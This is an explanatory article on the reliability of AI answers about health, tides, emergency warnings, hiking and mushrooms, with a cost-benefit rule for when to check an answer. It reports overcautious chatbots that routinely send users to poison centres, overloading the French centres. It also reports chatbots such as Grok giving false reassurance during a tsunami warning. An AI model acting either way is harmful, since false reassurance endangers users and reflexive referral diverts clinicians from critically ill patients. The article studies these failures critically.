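No single error rate applies to every AI health answer, and the evidence supports doubting some answers more than others. Current models recognize textbook emergencies well and make few dangerous statements about ordinary, well-documented problems. They do worse when the right advice depends on the particular patient or on how an illness is changing. The absence of a warning is also less reliable than what an answer does state, so it is only weak evidence that there is no danger.

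The same asymmetry applies to urgency. It is usually sensible to follow a chatbot's advice to go to hospital, because a false alarm takes up only a few hours. If the advice is to wait, people should still call a helpline when their symptoms are severe, getting worse, or not responding to the usual treatment.

People make these mistakes too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of about 1,500 children, nurses chose the same urgency as physicians for 53.1% of patients. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. So a triage error by an AI doesn't by itself show that a person would have done better. But unlike a chatbot, a nurse can see when a child in the waiting room is getting worse.

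No one knows how many people AI health answers have injured. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that when such an answer causes harm, there is no record of it outside the company's platform and users have nowhere to report it. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected drug side effects, has no equivalent for wrong doses given by chatbots. In November 2026, 115 British health organisations signed an open letter about this, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, says the letter asks the government for safety standards and proper monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patients.

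## Tides, mountains, mushrooms and emergency warnings

Harm from AI answers is easier to trace on coasts and mountains than in medicine, because rescuers can ask people how they planned their trip. In 2025 and 2026, some of those people had asked a chatbot.

Their questions were hard for a language model because the answers depended on a particular place and hour. A model can learn from its training text why there are usually two high tides a day, but not when the sea will cover a certain causeway next Tuesday. That time is one entry in a tide table, among others that would look just as plausible in a reply. Officials may replace an evacuation bulletin within the hour, while the old one stays on the web. So a model that searches can still retrieve a near match, such as yesterday's notice or the tides for another town. With a wild mushroom, there may be nothing to look up until someone has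 examined the specimen.

### Tides

People can walk to Sully Island, off South Wales, over a causeway at low tide. Two people planning the walk asked ChatGPT when low tide was. It told them 09:30, which was wrong by two hours, and the causeway was under water when they tried to return. Tangermann's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was* describes how a restaurant owner on the shore saw them wading and shouted at them through a megaphone to turn back. The coastguard then rescued them.

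*Planning a festive swim?* (Grice, BBC Wales, December 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave the BBC the same wrong time. On another attempt it was off by five hours, most of the time between low and high tide. Yet any search engine would have found several websites with the right time. HM Coastguard explained that AI tools draw on many sources, which may not be correct for a specific location. It recommended the Met Office or EasyTide, the UK Hydrographic Office's tide service.

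Steven Schockaert, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, suspects that ChatGPT misread a table, because language models learn from left-to-right text and can struggle to pick the correct value out of a grid. The size of the error fits his explanation. Tides come roughly 50 minutes later each day, so a time from the row for two or three days later would be about two hours late. But this is a guess, and ChatGPT may never have opened a table.

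A chatbot can't work out tide times from general knowledge. According to the UK Hydrographic Office's *EasyTide FAQs*, a prediction starts with a tide gauge that records the sea level at the place for between 30 days and 19 years. Analysts turn the record into a set of numbers unique to that location, and a computer program uses them to calculate future tides. Tide times vary widely around the coast. At the largest tides of the month, high water comes at around 7:00 in Plymouth, 13:30 in Greenock and 16:00 in London. If nobody has taken measurements at a place, the office can't give a prediction for it, but a chatbot may still produce a time.

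The official figures need care too. EasyTide lets users add an hour for British Summer Time, but doesn't remove it when the clocks go back. Its predictions also leave out the effects of weather. In the 1953 storm surge, the sea on England's east coast rose 2.4 to 3.0 metres higher than predicted.

Ordinary software can make the same kind of mistake as ChatGPT. In February 2025 the tide cut off three people and two dogs at Silverdale, on Morecambe Bay in north-west England. The people were waist-deep and had symptoms of hypothermia when rescuers reached them. Beyond Radio (2025) reports that they had relied on a tide app, which was showing times for a Silverdale in the United States. To remove the risk of choosing the wrong town, the local rescue charity has put up signs along that shore with a code that people can scan for the tides at Heysham, the nearest port.

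Many people also misread correct tables. In a survey by Bangor University and the RNLI, the lifeboat charity for Britain and Ireland, only 24% of the public could read a tide table well enough to avoid being cut off. One family checked the times before visiting the beach at Fleetwood but didn't know that high and low tide come at different times, and a lifeboat had to rescue them. The charity's crews and lifeguards dealt with 7,971 such incidents in a decade. The RNLI's *Eight people rescued from Sully Island in five days* describes two lifeboat launches in a single week for people stranded on the island.

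The ChatGPT rescue shows that this error can happen, but not how often, or whether people who ask a chatbot get cut off more often than people who read a tide table themselves. A chatbot might even help the three in four who can't use one, if they give it the official times for the right beach and ask it to explain them.

### Emergency warnings

On 29 July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. The warning was still in force and the waves had not yet arrived when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the center had cancelled it at 3:23 p.m. because the data showed no significant waves. "Hawaii is safe," it added. Four minutes later, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations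 were under way.

Each user saw one confident reply and had no reason to suspect that someone else was getting the opposite. The Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025) says the center actually lowered the warning to an advisory at 10:39 p.m., more than seven hours after the cancellation that Grok had reported. Anyone who stayed on the beach because of Grok was lucky that the tsunami did no major damage.

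The Kauai agency corrected its notice ten minutes after issuing it, to make clear that people no longer needed to evacuate. It put the correction and its time at the top of the page, where every later reader would see it, whereas Grok's second answer did not help the people who had read the first.

Some users also complained about Google's AI Overviews that evening, although one critic had made the summary appear by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that Search updates quickly and that it now had an alert feature for people looking up the tsunami.

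A chatbot can also be unreliable when the responsible agency runs it. Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, launched one in 2025, and the news organisation CalMatters tested it. The bot sometimes correctly answered that law enforcement issues evacuation orders and sometimes replied that it didn't know, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). The investigation, also published by Route Fifty (2025), found that the bot listed supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag". *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the agency should have drawn evacuation data automatically from the counties' systems and displayed it on its website. That seems right for a fact that changes by the hour, because a database query returns the current order or nothing,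 and the result doesn't depend on how somebody words the question.

### What live data changes

The best test of this on a recent model began with a single mistake. Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen was trying out a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version of it without access to official alerts stated that there were none, when the National Weather Service had issued two. To find out how common such errors were, Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, recorded real alerts for American cities over four days in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered for 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one, under different conditions:

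| What the model had | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm with no alert | Moderate or greater alarm with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's full instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, and an instruction to admit it | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |

False reassurance here means describing calm conditions, or no immediate threat, during an official alert. None of the replies repeated the Tucson mistake of denying outright that an alert existed. Such a denial would at least have given the user a definite claim to check.

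Without the alerts, the model's warnings were as unreliable as its reassurances, since it raised some alarm in 31 of the 32 places where nothing was wrong. Telling it to admit that it couldn't see live alerts made no significant difference to false reassurance, and it made the admission in only 12 of 69 replies. So a reply without that admission may still come from a model that has seen no alerts. When Fadurudeen asked only how to prepare in a named city, with no other instructions, the model always asked what the person was preparing for, so it neither reassured nor warned anyone.

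An early version of the test used live data that included ten tsunami warnings, all of which turned out to be messages the weather service had sent to check its own system. The assistant's software had no filter for these messages, so it could have presented one to a user as a real warning.

The study was small, and Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled all the replies, and chose the final categories after seeing the first results. The computer collecting the alerts was in sleep mode 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. The study also ran in late October, when there were almost no tornadoes or hurricanes. Even so, the fall from 26 false reassurances in 69 cases to none is too large to be chance.

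Chatbots that can search the web have become good at recent facts in general. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which six chatbots answered 150 multiple-choice questions a day, drawn from that day's BBC News. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 95.0%, but one wrong answer in twenty is too many for an evacuation order. Accuracy also dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false assumption. Someone in Hilo is therefore better off asking "Is there a tsunami warning for Hilo now?" than "Why did they cancel the tsunami warning?", which assumes the warning was cancelled.

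By late 2026 people could also link a chatbot to official data through a connector, software that lets the chatbot request information from another service. The UK Hydrographic Office (2021) already published tide predictions in a form that other programs can read. *UK Tidal Predictions with AI*, a page from the connector supplier MCPBundles, describes a connector that covers 607 British tide stations. The company's *Connect NWS Weather Alerts to any MCP client in minutes* describes another that brings American weather alerts into ChatGPT or Claude.

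A connector could have prevented the error at Sully Island, but users have to add it themselves, and someone who asks a chatbot about the tide on the way to the beach probably hasn't. The British one also covers only today and the next six days, so in early December it can't give the tides for a Boxing Day swim. And the chatbot still has to choose the right station, which the app failed to do at Silverdale. If the reply names the station, the walker can notice such a mistake before confirming the time with the official table.

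### Mountains

Hikers can get better data through chatbots too. Globetrender's *AllTrails’ CTO James Graham on the algorithmic outdoors* reports that AllTrails, a popular hiking app, was linked to ChatGPT in November 2025. TIME (2026) reports that AllTrails receives information on trail conditions from more than 800 organisations.

Such information might have helped two hikers on Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver, in April 2025. They had planned their route with ChatGPT and Google Maps, and ran into snow. Landymore reports on the news site Futurism that they were wearing flat-soled sneakers, so the rescuers asked for their sizes and carried up boots and ski poles. In The Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025), the rescue team warns that neither tool is always best for navigating the backcountry, because conditions change fast with elevation.

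The chatbot doesn't deserve all the blame. The same team later rescued hikers who had planned a long ridge walk with Google Maps. The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, reports that the app estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes for a route that can take 8 to 14 hours. When a helicopter lifted a 16-year-old off a ledge on nearby Crown Mountain, news stories focused on his use of Claude, but he later said he had also used Google Maps and AllTrails. The link to ChatGPT is clearer in a Polish case from July 2026. *ChatGPT’s hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that ChatGPT directed two people onto a traverse they didn't have the skills to cross, and that they also had to be rescued by helicopter.

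Skill and judgement matter at least as much as data in these cases. At the end of August 2026, three novices used Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. They reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the turnaround time rangers recommend. One of them hurt a knee on the way down, and they spent the night in a canyon. The county sheriff's office blamed Gemini for advising them to take far too little food and water. But Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) that "it wasn't terrible information" and that the men had made bad decisions. Meyers has the better argument, because more food would have made the night less miserable but wouldn't have got them off the summit before dark.

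Two walkers on Cader Idris in Wales had even better information and still needed rescuing. They had used AI for the forecast and the kit list, and Grice reports that the rescue team's leader thought them reasonably well prepared. They seem to have known that the wind at the top would reach 60 mph, but they didn't understand what that meant, and they climbed on the day Storm Amy hit Britain. Once stuck, they asked an AI what to do, and that helped. Before setting out, they could have asked it what a 60 mph wind does to people on a summit and whether beginners should go. A ranger or an experienced local walker would probably have told them without being asked.

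Rescue statistics don't yet show a rise that could be due to AI. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park who use AI for travel information went from zero to 26% in about a year. But Meyers's office on Mount Shasta was having an average year, with around a dozen rescues. Search and rescue teams in Wyoming had taken 312 calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At that pace the year would end with about 385 calls, close to the 2024 total. Weather and visitor numbers also affect these totals, so a few extra rescues caused by chatbots would not stand out.

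### Mushrooms and home canning

Live data doesn't help identify a mushroom, because identification depends on examining the mushroom itself. The death cap, one of the deadliest species, has a sac at the base of its stem that is often underground. If a forager cuts the stem and photographs the cap, the photo won't show the sac, and a chatbot can't dig it up or smell the mushroom. *Mushrooming Risk*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, concludes that telling edible species from toxic ones takes real-world skills that AI can't reliably match.

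Published accuracy figures for mushroom identification vary widely. The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology summarises a 2023 study in which phone apps correctly identified poisonous mushrooms 30% to 44% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification* describes a model trained on 2,500 images that scored over 92% in trials. Classifying a prepared set of pictures is easier than identifying whatever mushroom someone has found. Even at 92% accuracy, about one identification in twelve would be wrong, and mistaking a death cap for an edible species can kill.

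Neither figure measures how well a 2026 chatbot identifies a mushroom from a photograph. A current model may well beat the 2023 apps, but it would have to be tested specifically on deadly species before anyone could sensibly rely on it to decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, accepts apps only as educational or supporting tools. It cites ANSES, the French food safety agency, which advises people not to eat any mushroom that only an app has identified. The review also warns that someone who already feels ill may delay seeing a doctor because the app identified the mushroom as harmless.

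People were poisoned after relying on mushroom identification apps before chatbots existed. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You* mentions an Oregon family who went to hospital in 2015 after an app indicated that their mushrooms were safe. Chatbots can also give dangerous cooking advice. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* describes a bot called FungiFriend that recommended "sautéing in butter" for a species that accumulates arsenic.

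A printed guide isn't automatically safer. Fortune's *AI-written mushroom hunting guides sold on Amazon potentially deadly* (2023) reports that the New York Mycological Society urged people to buy only from known authors and foragers after AI-written foraging books appeared on Amazon. A chatbot can reasonably help a beginner find the nearest mushroom society or explain which parts of the specimen to bring, but the decision to eat the mushroom should wait until an expert has examined it in person.

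Home canning, which preserves food by heating it in sealed jars, does have written answers, but each applies to only one exact recipe. If the heating is too short or the food isn't acidic enough, the bacteria that cause botulism can grow inside the jar, often without changing how the food looks or smells. OSU Extension's *July 2026 FCS Newsletter* (2026), from Oklahoma State University's public advice service, warns that even a small change in ingredients, acidity, processing time or jar size can affect safety. So a recipe that a model assembles from two good ones may be dangerous even if every line came from a reliable page.

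Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots get canning instructions wrong. The newsletter recommends research-based recipes, such as those in the US Department of Agriculture's canning guide, over AI-generated ones. It also cautions that old family recipes may not meet current safety advice, so those need checking too.

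## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

A cook can compare an old canning recipe with the Department of Agriculture's guide in ten minutes. Getting an expert to examine a basket of mushrooms may take an afternoon, and a call to a helpline takes up the responder's time as well as the caller's. A simple calculation compares the time and effort a check takes with the harm it is likely to prevent.

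### The rule

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI answer is wrong.
- *L* is the average loss if someone acts on a wrong answer.
- *q* is the chance that the check catches the error, if there is one.
- *c* is the cost of the check in money, time and trouble.

Someone who acts on the answer without checking it will lose *p* × *L* on average. Someone who checks always pays *c*, and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper policy when

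*c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *q* × *L* gives the threshold, *p\** = *c* / (*q* × *L*). The answer is worth checking if the probability that it is wrong is higher than *p\**.

The approach comes from medicine. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor deciding whether to test or treat a patient who might have a disease, when the test is imperfect and the treatment can do harm. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile when the probability is between the two.

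An AI answer can also be so doubtful that it isn't worth checking. Someone unsure whether a mushroom is safe can throw it away without consulting anyone and lose only a meal. This reasoning applies less to a dose or a tide time, because checking the answer also provides the correct one.

The inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Question | *L* | *c* | *q* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I use yogurt instead of buttermilk in this cake? | £5 | £0.50 | 0.9 | 11% |
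| Is this rice still good? (healthy adult) | £15 | £0.50 | 0.9 | 3.7% |
| Is this rice still good? (frail grandparent) | £500 | £0.50 | 0.9 | 1 in 900 |
| When will the tide cover this causeway? | £20,000 | £0.50 | 0.95 | 1 in 38,000 |

A wrong answer about the cake wastes £5 of ingredients. Checking a baking site takes 50p worth of time and would catch the error nine times in ten, so it is worth doing only if the chance of an error is above 0.50 / (0.9 × 5), or about 11%. A cook who thinks the chatbot is 95% likely to be right should bake the cake without checking.

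If acting on a wrong time for the causeway carries a 1% chance of death, and a death counts as a loss of £2 million, then *L* is £20,000 and the threshold is 0.50 / (0.95 × 20,000), or about 1 in 38,000. ChatGPT has already given a wrong answer about Sully Island. To show that a chatbot's error rate is below this threshold, researchers would have to ask it roughly 114,000 tide questions without finding an error.

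Nobody knows the true chance of drowning after a wrong tide time, and people may reasonably object to putting a price on a life. But the conclusion doesn't depend on getting these numbers right. If both the chance of death and the value of a life are ten times lower, *L* falls to £200 and the threshold is still only 1 in 380. Severity comes first when sorting questions because *L* is 4,000 times larger for the causeway than for the cake, while looking something up costs about the same.

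You can use the same formula to compare two checks. Asking the same chatbot again takes almost no effort, but it may repeat its mistake. If asking again catches 10 errors in 100 and the official table catches 95, using the table prevents more than nine times as much loss for perhaps a minute's extra work.

### When the check misleads

A check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The walker may read the wrong row of the tide table, or look up a town of the same name in another country. Let *r* be the chance that a check makes someone reject a right answer, and *M* the loss that follows. Checking is then worthwhile when

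*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *M*,

and the threshold becomes (*c* + *r* × *M*) / (*q* × *L* + *r* × *M*).

Suppose a walker misreads the table 5% of the time and always believes it over the chatbot. A misreading is as dangerous as a wrong AI answer, so *M* is also £20,000, and the threshold rises from 1 in 38,000 to 5%. The walker is now choosing between two fallible sources, and the cost of looking at the table hardly matters. Many people can't read a tide table well enough to avoid being cut off, and for them *r* could be much higher than 5%.

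The danger mostly disappears if the walker crosses only when both sources agree that it's safe, because the most they can then lose by misreading the table is a walk. If a lost walk is worth £20, the threshold drops back to about 1 in 12,700. When the sources disagree, a second look at the table or a call to someone who knows the beach may save the walk too.

### What error rates can supply

The rule still needs a value for *p*. The best-known figure for AI Overviews comes from a test of 4,326 Google searches that the start-up Oumi ran for *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

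*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested the summaries. Software ran each search and saved the summary and the passages it cited. GPT-5 then compared the summary's answer with the known one, and Oumi's model checked whether the passages supported each claim. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 summaries that Oumi could assess fully, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported.

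The "50%" in Webb's title counts summaries that gave the right answer but also contained at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support, so it isn't an error rate. For someone who only wants the answer, *p* is about 9%. It could be higher for someone who acts on the rest of the summary, since Oumi didn't test whether the additional claims were true. Missing support also makes checking harder, because a reader who can't find the claim at the link has to look elsewhere.

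Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another and relied on an old benchmark that contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Webb replies that people checked a sample of the judgments by hand, and that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version of the questions. That is a fair answer to the complaint about grading, although one of the hand-checked samples had only 25 summaries. It does little to answer the complaint about real searches. A Carnegie Mellon researcher quoted in Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* considers that complaint "somewhat valid".

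The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI built from questions that one of its older models had answered incorrectly. People don't usually ask Google questions this tricky, so 9% is probably too high for everyday searches. But OpenAI also required every question to have a single indisputable answer that never changes. That excludes questions about tonight's evacuation order or tomorrow's tides, for which 9% could be much too low.

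Some of the mistakes resemble the ones that matter for safety. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. A model could make the same kind of mistake with a correct tide table and give the wrong time.

The other widely used figures measure how often models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open-ended questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model may decline to answer without losing marks. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

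This rate varies widely between models. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In autumn 2026, the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

None of these rates is *p*, because they leave out the questions the models got right. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions in 100. One guesses on 4% of the other 40, which adds about 1.6 wrong answers, so about 2.6% of all its answers are wrong. The other guesses on 59%, which adds about 24 wrong answers, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. These percentages are the ones that matter to a user, who sees only the answers a model gives. They would be lower on ordinary questions, because the test is deliberately hard. Artificial Analysis reported that the most accurate model in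 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% right.

Companies' own figures can also vary. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI had changed this to 2% by 5:20 that afternoon and kept revising it, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Such figures are a weak basis for deciding whether to trust an answer about medicine, because they can halve in an afternoon without any change in what users receive.

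A chatbot's average accuracy, even when measured perfectly, can be a poor guide to its accuracy on one question. Suppose a chatbot gets 99% of 900 easy questions right, and 10% of 100 hard ones. Its average is about 90%, which describes neither group. A question about a local tide time may well be in the hard group, but the user couldn't tell that from the average. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Ortiz that users who know the summaries are right 90% of the time convince themselves that their own query falls within that 90%.

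A better estimate starts from the average and goes up if the answer depends on a place, an hour or a particular patient.

For serious questions, a rough estimate of the error rate is enough. Checking the tide time costs 50p and prevents an average loss of £1,710 if the error rate is 9%, or £19 if it is 0.1%. Precision matters more for the cake, because 9% is just below the 11% at which a check becomes worth its cost. But a cook who overestimates the error rate and checks needlessly wastes only about 10p.

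### Emergencies

In an emergency, the main drawback of checking is delay. If each minute without help adds one percentage point to someone's risk of dying, and a death is valued as a £2 million loss, each minute of delay costs £20,000, and three minutes spent comparing websites cost £60,000. If a chatbot's answer is to call an ambulance, checking it first could at most prevent an unnecessary call-out.

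If the chatbot has said to wait, the right way to check is to call emergency services. The operator can judge how urgent the situation is and send help at the same time. When the emergency is obvious, the call should come before any question to a chatbot, because asking one can take as long as a search.

With other dangers, people can act first and check afterwards. Someone on a beach who hears a tsunami siren can walk uphill and read the official bulletin there, and loses very little if the alarm was false.

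According to a notice on denetha.ca (2026), Canada's national poison line is for cases that aren't life-threatening, and people should call 911 if someone is unconscious, not breathing or having a seizure. A parent whose child seems well after swallowing something can call the poison line. The call usually takes a few minutes, but it also occupies a line that someone else may need.

### The French poison centres

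On 23 July 2026 Google introduced AI Overviews in France. That summer, calls to the country's poison centres rose sharply. Agence France-Presse reported on the centres in November, in a dispatch that Noovo Info published as *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026).

The Paris centre handles about 40,000 poisonings a year and works day and night with ambulance crews and emergency departments. The calls on nurse Maria Blas's screen included an overdose of Doliprane, a French brand of paracetamol, and a child who had swallowed soap. Other callers asked whether they could eat a yogurt 24 hours past its date, or a salad that had contained a slug. Blas told AFP that she had no time for a coffee or the toilet, and that staff ate in front of their screens.

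Jérôme Langrand, who runs the centre, said that its activity had at times more than doubled since the summaries appeared. He estimates that at least half of callers say they have consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologise for ringing about something that seems minor to them, but explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. Pharmacy and medical students have come in to help, but two doctors have already stopped working shifts there.

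In July and August, calls to poison centres rose by 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon, 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille. Katharina von Fabeck, who heads the Marseille centre, told AFP that the increase there had since reached 140%. The centre takes 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and calls continue through the night, when only one clinician is on duty. The hourly figure is probably for busy evenings, since it would mean 140 calls in three and a half hours, and Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*, puts the average for a whole day at 200.

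Marseille has a single line for everyone, so a person worried about a slug may be ahead of an intensive-care doctor whose patient is in a coma and urgently needs an antidote. Von Fabeck said that waits used to be short but could now have serious consequences for such patients. Staff must also record every call, however trivial, which takes more of their time.

The timing and the callers' own accounts make AI a likely cause. If calls have doubled, half of them are additional, which fits Langrand's estimate. But that is only an estimate, and some of those people would have called anyway. Google's launch alone also can't explain why calls increased more than three times as much in Marseille as in Toulouse.

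Belgium's experience so far has been milder. Its poison centre received 64,775 calls in 2025, only 1.33% more than the year before, according to Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The centre noticed people calling after using AI, some of them because they wanted an expert to confirm the answer. It describes some of these referrals as very relevant, while others involved no risk of poisoning.

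### Right for each caller, harmful in total

The French callers were mostly acting sensibly. Suppose the person with the slug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing treatment they would otherwise miss, and missing it would cost £20,000 on average. If the centre catches the problem 95% of the time, the call is worth £1.90 to the caller. It costs 50p of their time, so by the rule they should ring.

That calculation leaves out the cost to other people. Suppose that on a busy evening each call has a 1 in 500 chance of delaying a doctor who has a critically ill patient, and that the delay raises the patient's risk of death by one percentage point. Each call then costs other people £40 on average. A thousand calls like the one about the slug would benefit the callers by £1,400 and cost other people £40,000.

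Adding this cost, *e*, to the caller's own cost, *c*, raises the threshold to (*c* + *e*) / (*q* × *L*), which in this example is about 1 in 470 instead of 1 in 38,000. The probability is still far above that for a parent whose child may have swallowed someone else's heart tablets, and that parent should call immediately, even if the line is busy. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, likewise stresses that the centres' alarm shouldn't deter anyone who really suspects a poisoning.

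A call adds almost nothing to other people's wait on a quiet morning with several people answering, but the added delay climbs steeply as the line gets busier. For a centre with one clinician, where calls arrive at random and average four minutes but vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as four minutes multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*). Here *u* is the share of time the clinician is busy. At six calls an hour, the average wait is under three minutes. At 12 an hour, it is 16 minutes, so doubling the calls makes the wait six times as long. At 15 an hour, the clinician can't keep up and the queue keeps growing.

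Neither the caller nor the chatbot that supplies the phone number has any of this information. The chatbot's developer risks blame for a missed poisoning but loses nothing from an unnecessary call, so it has a strong reason to make the chatbot cautious. Researchers who tested ChatGPT Health on mild cases found the same bias, in the form of over-triage. An overly cautious product can reach a whole country on the day it launches, so the number of users matters far more here than it does to someone checking a single answer.

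Constant referral also makes the advice less useful. If an AI recommends the poison centre for a slug as readily as for an overdose, the reader learns almost nothing from the recommendation about which is dangerous.

People can follow the usual advice to go to the authoritative source by reading a published source instead of phoning someone. A million people can read a label or an official page about food dates without delaying anyone, so *e* is zero. When a published source answers the question, it is the better check for the reader and for everybody else. A phone call is worth any delay it causes others when the answer depends on details that a page can't cover, such as how much a particular child swallowed and when.

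### What the centres propose

On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for another €2 million a year, about €250,000 for each of the eight centres. The ministry told AFP it was studying solutions. More staff would shorten the queue quickly, because waits fall as steeply as they rise. But some of the money would pay clinicians to answer low-risk questions, such as those about yogurt.

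The centres are considering a recorded greeting that would ask callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. This would suit the person with the slug, but it could be dangerous for someone who has taken an overdose of paracetamol and may feel well at first, or who has eaten a death cap, which causes no symptoms for hours. A safer message would tell anyone who has swallowed a medicine, a wild mushroom or an unknown chemical to stay on the line. A separate number for hospitals would let them get through about the patient in a coma however many other people rang.

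Another proposal is to put more answers on the centres' websites. Belgium's centre launched a new site for this purpose on 1 December 2025. In its annual report, the centre treats a decline in requests for information as a sign that the site and its other publicity are working, but the site was online for only the last month of 2025. Noovo Info reports that the French centres think it is too early to know whether it has helped. A good page could also improve AI answers if the models retrieve it.

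The centres also want AI companies to stop their chatbots recommending a call so routinely. A doctor has written to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to ask for better answers, but had received no reply when AFP published its report. The companies could make this change faster than a hospital can hire a toxicologist. They would have to make it carefully, though, because Antipov reports that the specialists don't want to discourage calls, for fear of missing a real poisoning. A chatbot could ask what the person swallowed, how much, and how long ago, and give the centre's number at once if the answers are worrying or the person doesn't know. Before releasing that version, a company would need to count the poisonings it misses as well as the calls it prevents.

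## Checking an answer against its source

The way someone checks an AI answer determines whether the check can catch an error. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" feels like checking but rarely brings in new information. A check with a good chance of catching a mistake has five steps:

1. Pick out the one claim that the action depends on.
2. Find out who is responsible for that fact.
3. Reach them by a route that the AI did not supply.
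4. Compare the number, unit, date, place and exceptions.
5. If the two disagree, follow the source or ask a person.

An AI answer about a child's fever may contain a dozen claims, but a parent about to pour the medicine only needs to check the dose. Writing the claim out in full, for example "a 14 kg child can have 8 mL of this liquid now", helps the parent see that it depends on the liquid's strength and the time of the last dose, which the AI answer may not mention.

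The body responsible for a fact is usually the one that would have to correct it if it were wrong. A chatbot can often name that body, because the agencies that compute tide tables or approve medicine labels rarely change and many web pages name them. But people should get the phone number or web address from somewhere else, such as the packet, the pharmacy's label, or a bookmark they saved earlier. One chatbot in the Oxford trial gave foreign phone numbers to people in Britain. Scammers can also put a false helpline number on a web page, and a model that retrieves the page may repeat it.

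People should read the source and write down the relevant information before they look at the AI answer again. Otherwise they tend to search for the figure they already have in mind and stop when they find it. Matching numbers can also have different units, such as 8 mL and 8 mg, or a child's weight in kilograms and in pounds. Exceptions need the most care, because a summary can leave out a "do not take this if" warning even when every sentence it includes is accurate.

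If the label lists 4 mL and the chatbot gives 8 mL, averaging the two would give the child 6 mL, 50% more than the right dose. Asking the chatbot which dose is right would mean relying on the system the parent is trying to check. A pharmacist can explain why the figures differ, and until then the parent should follow the label.

Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?* advises telling the chatbot to use only reputable sources, following its links to check that they are trustworthy and that the summary is accurate, and discussing the result with a doctor. Following the links can expose a claim that the page doesn't support, but it can't reveal that the model used the wrong page, such as a dosing chart for a different country's medicine.

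### Lateral reading

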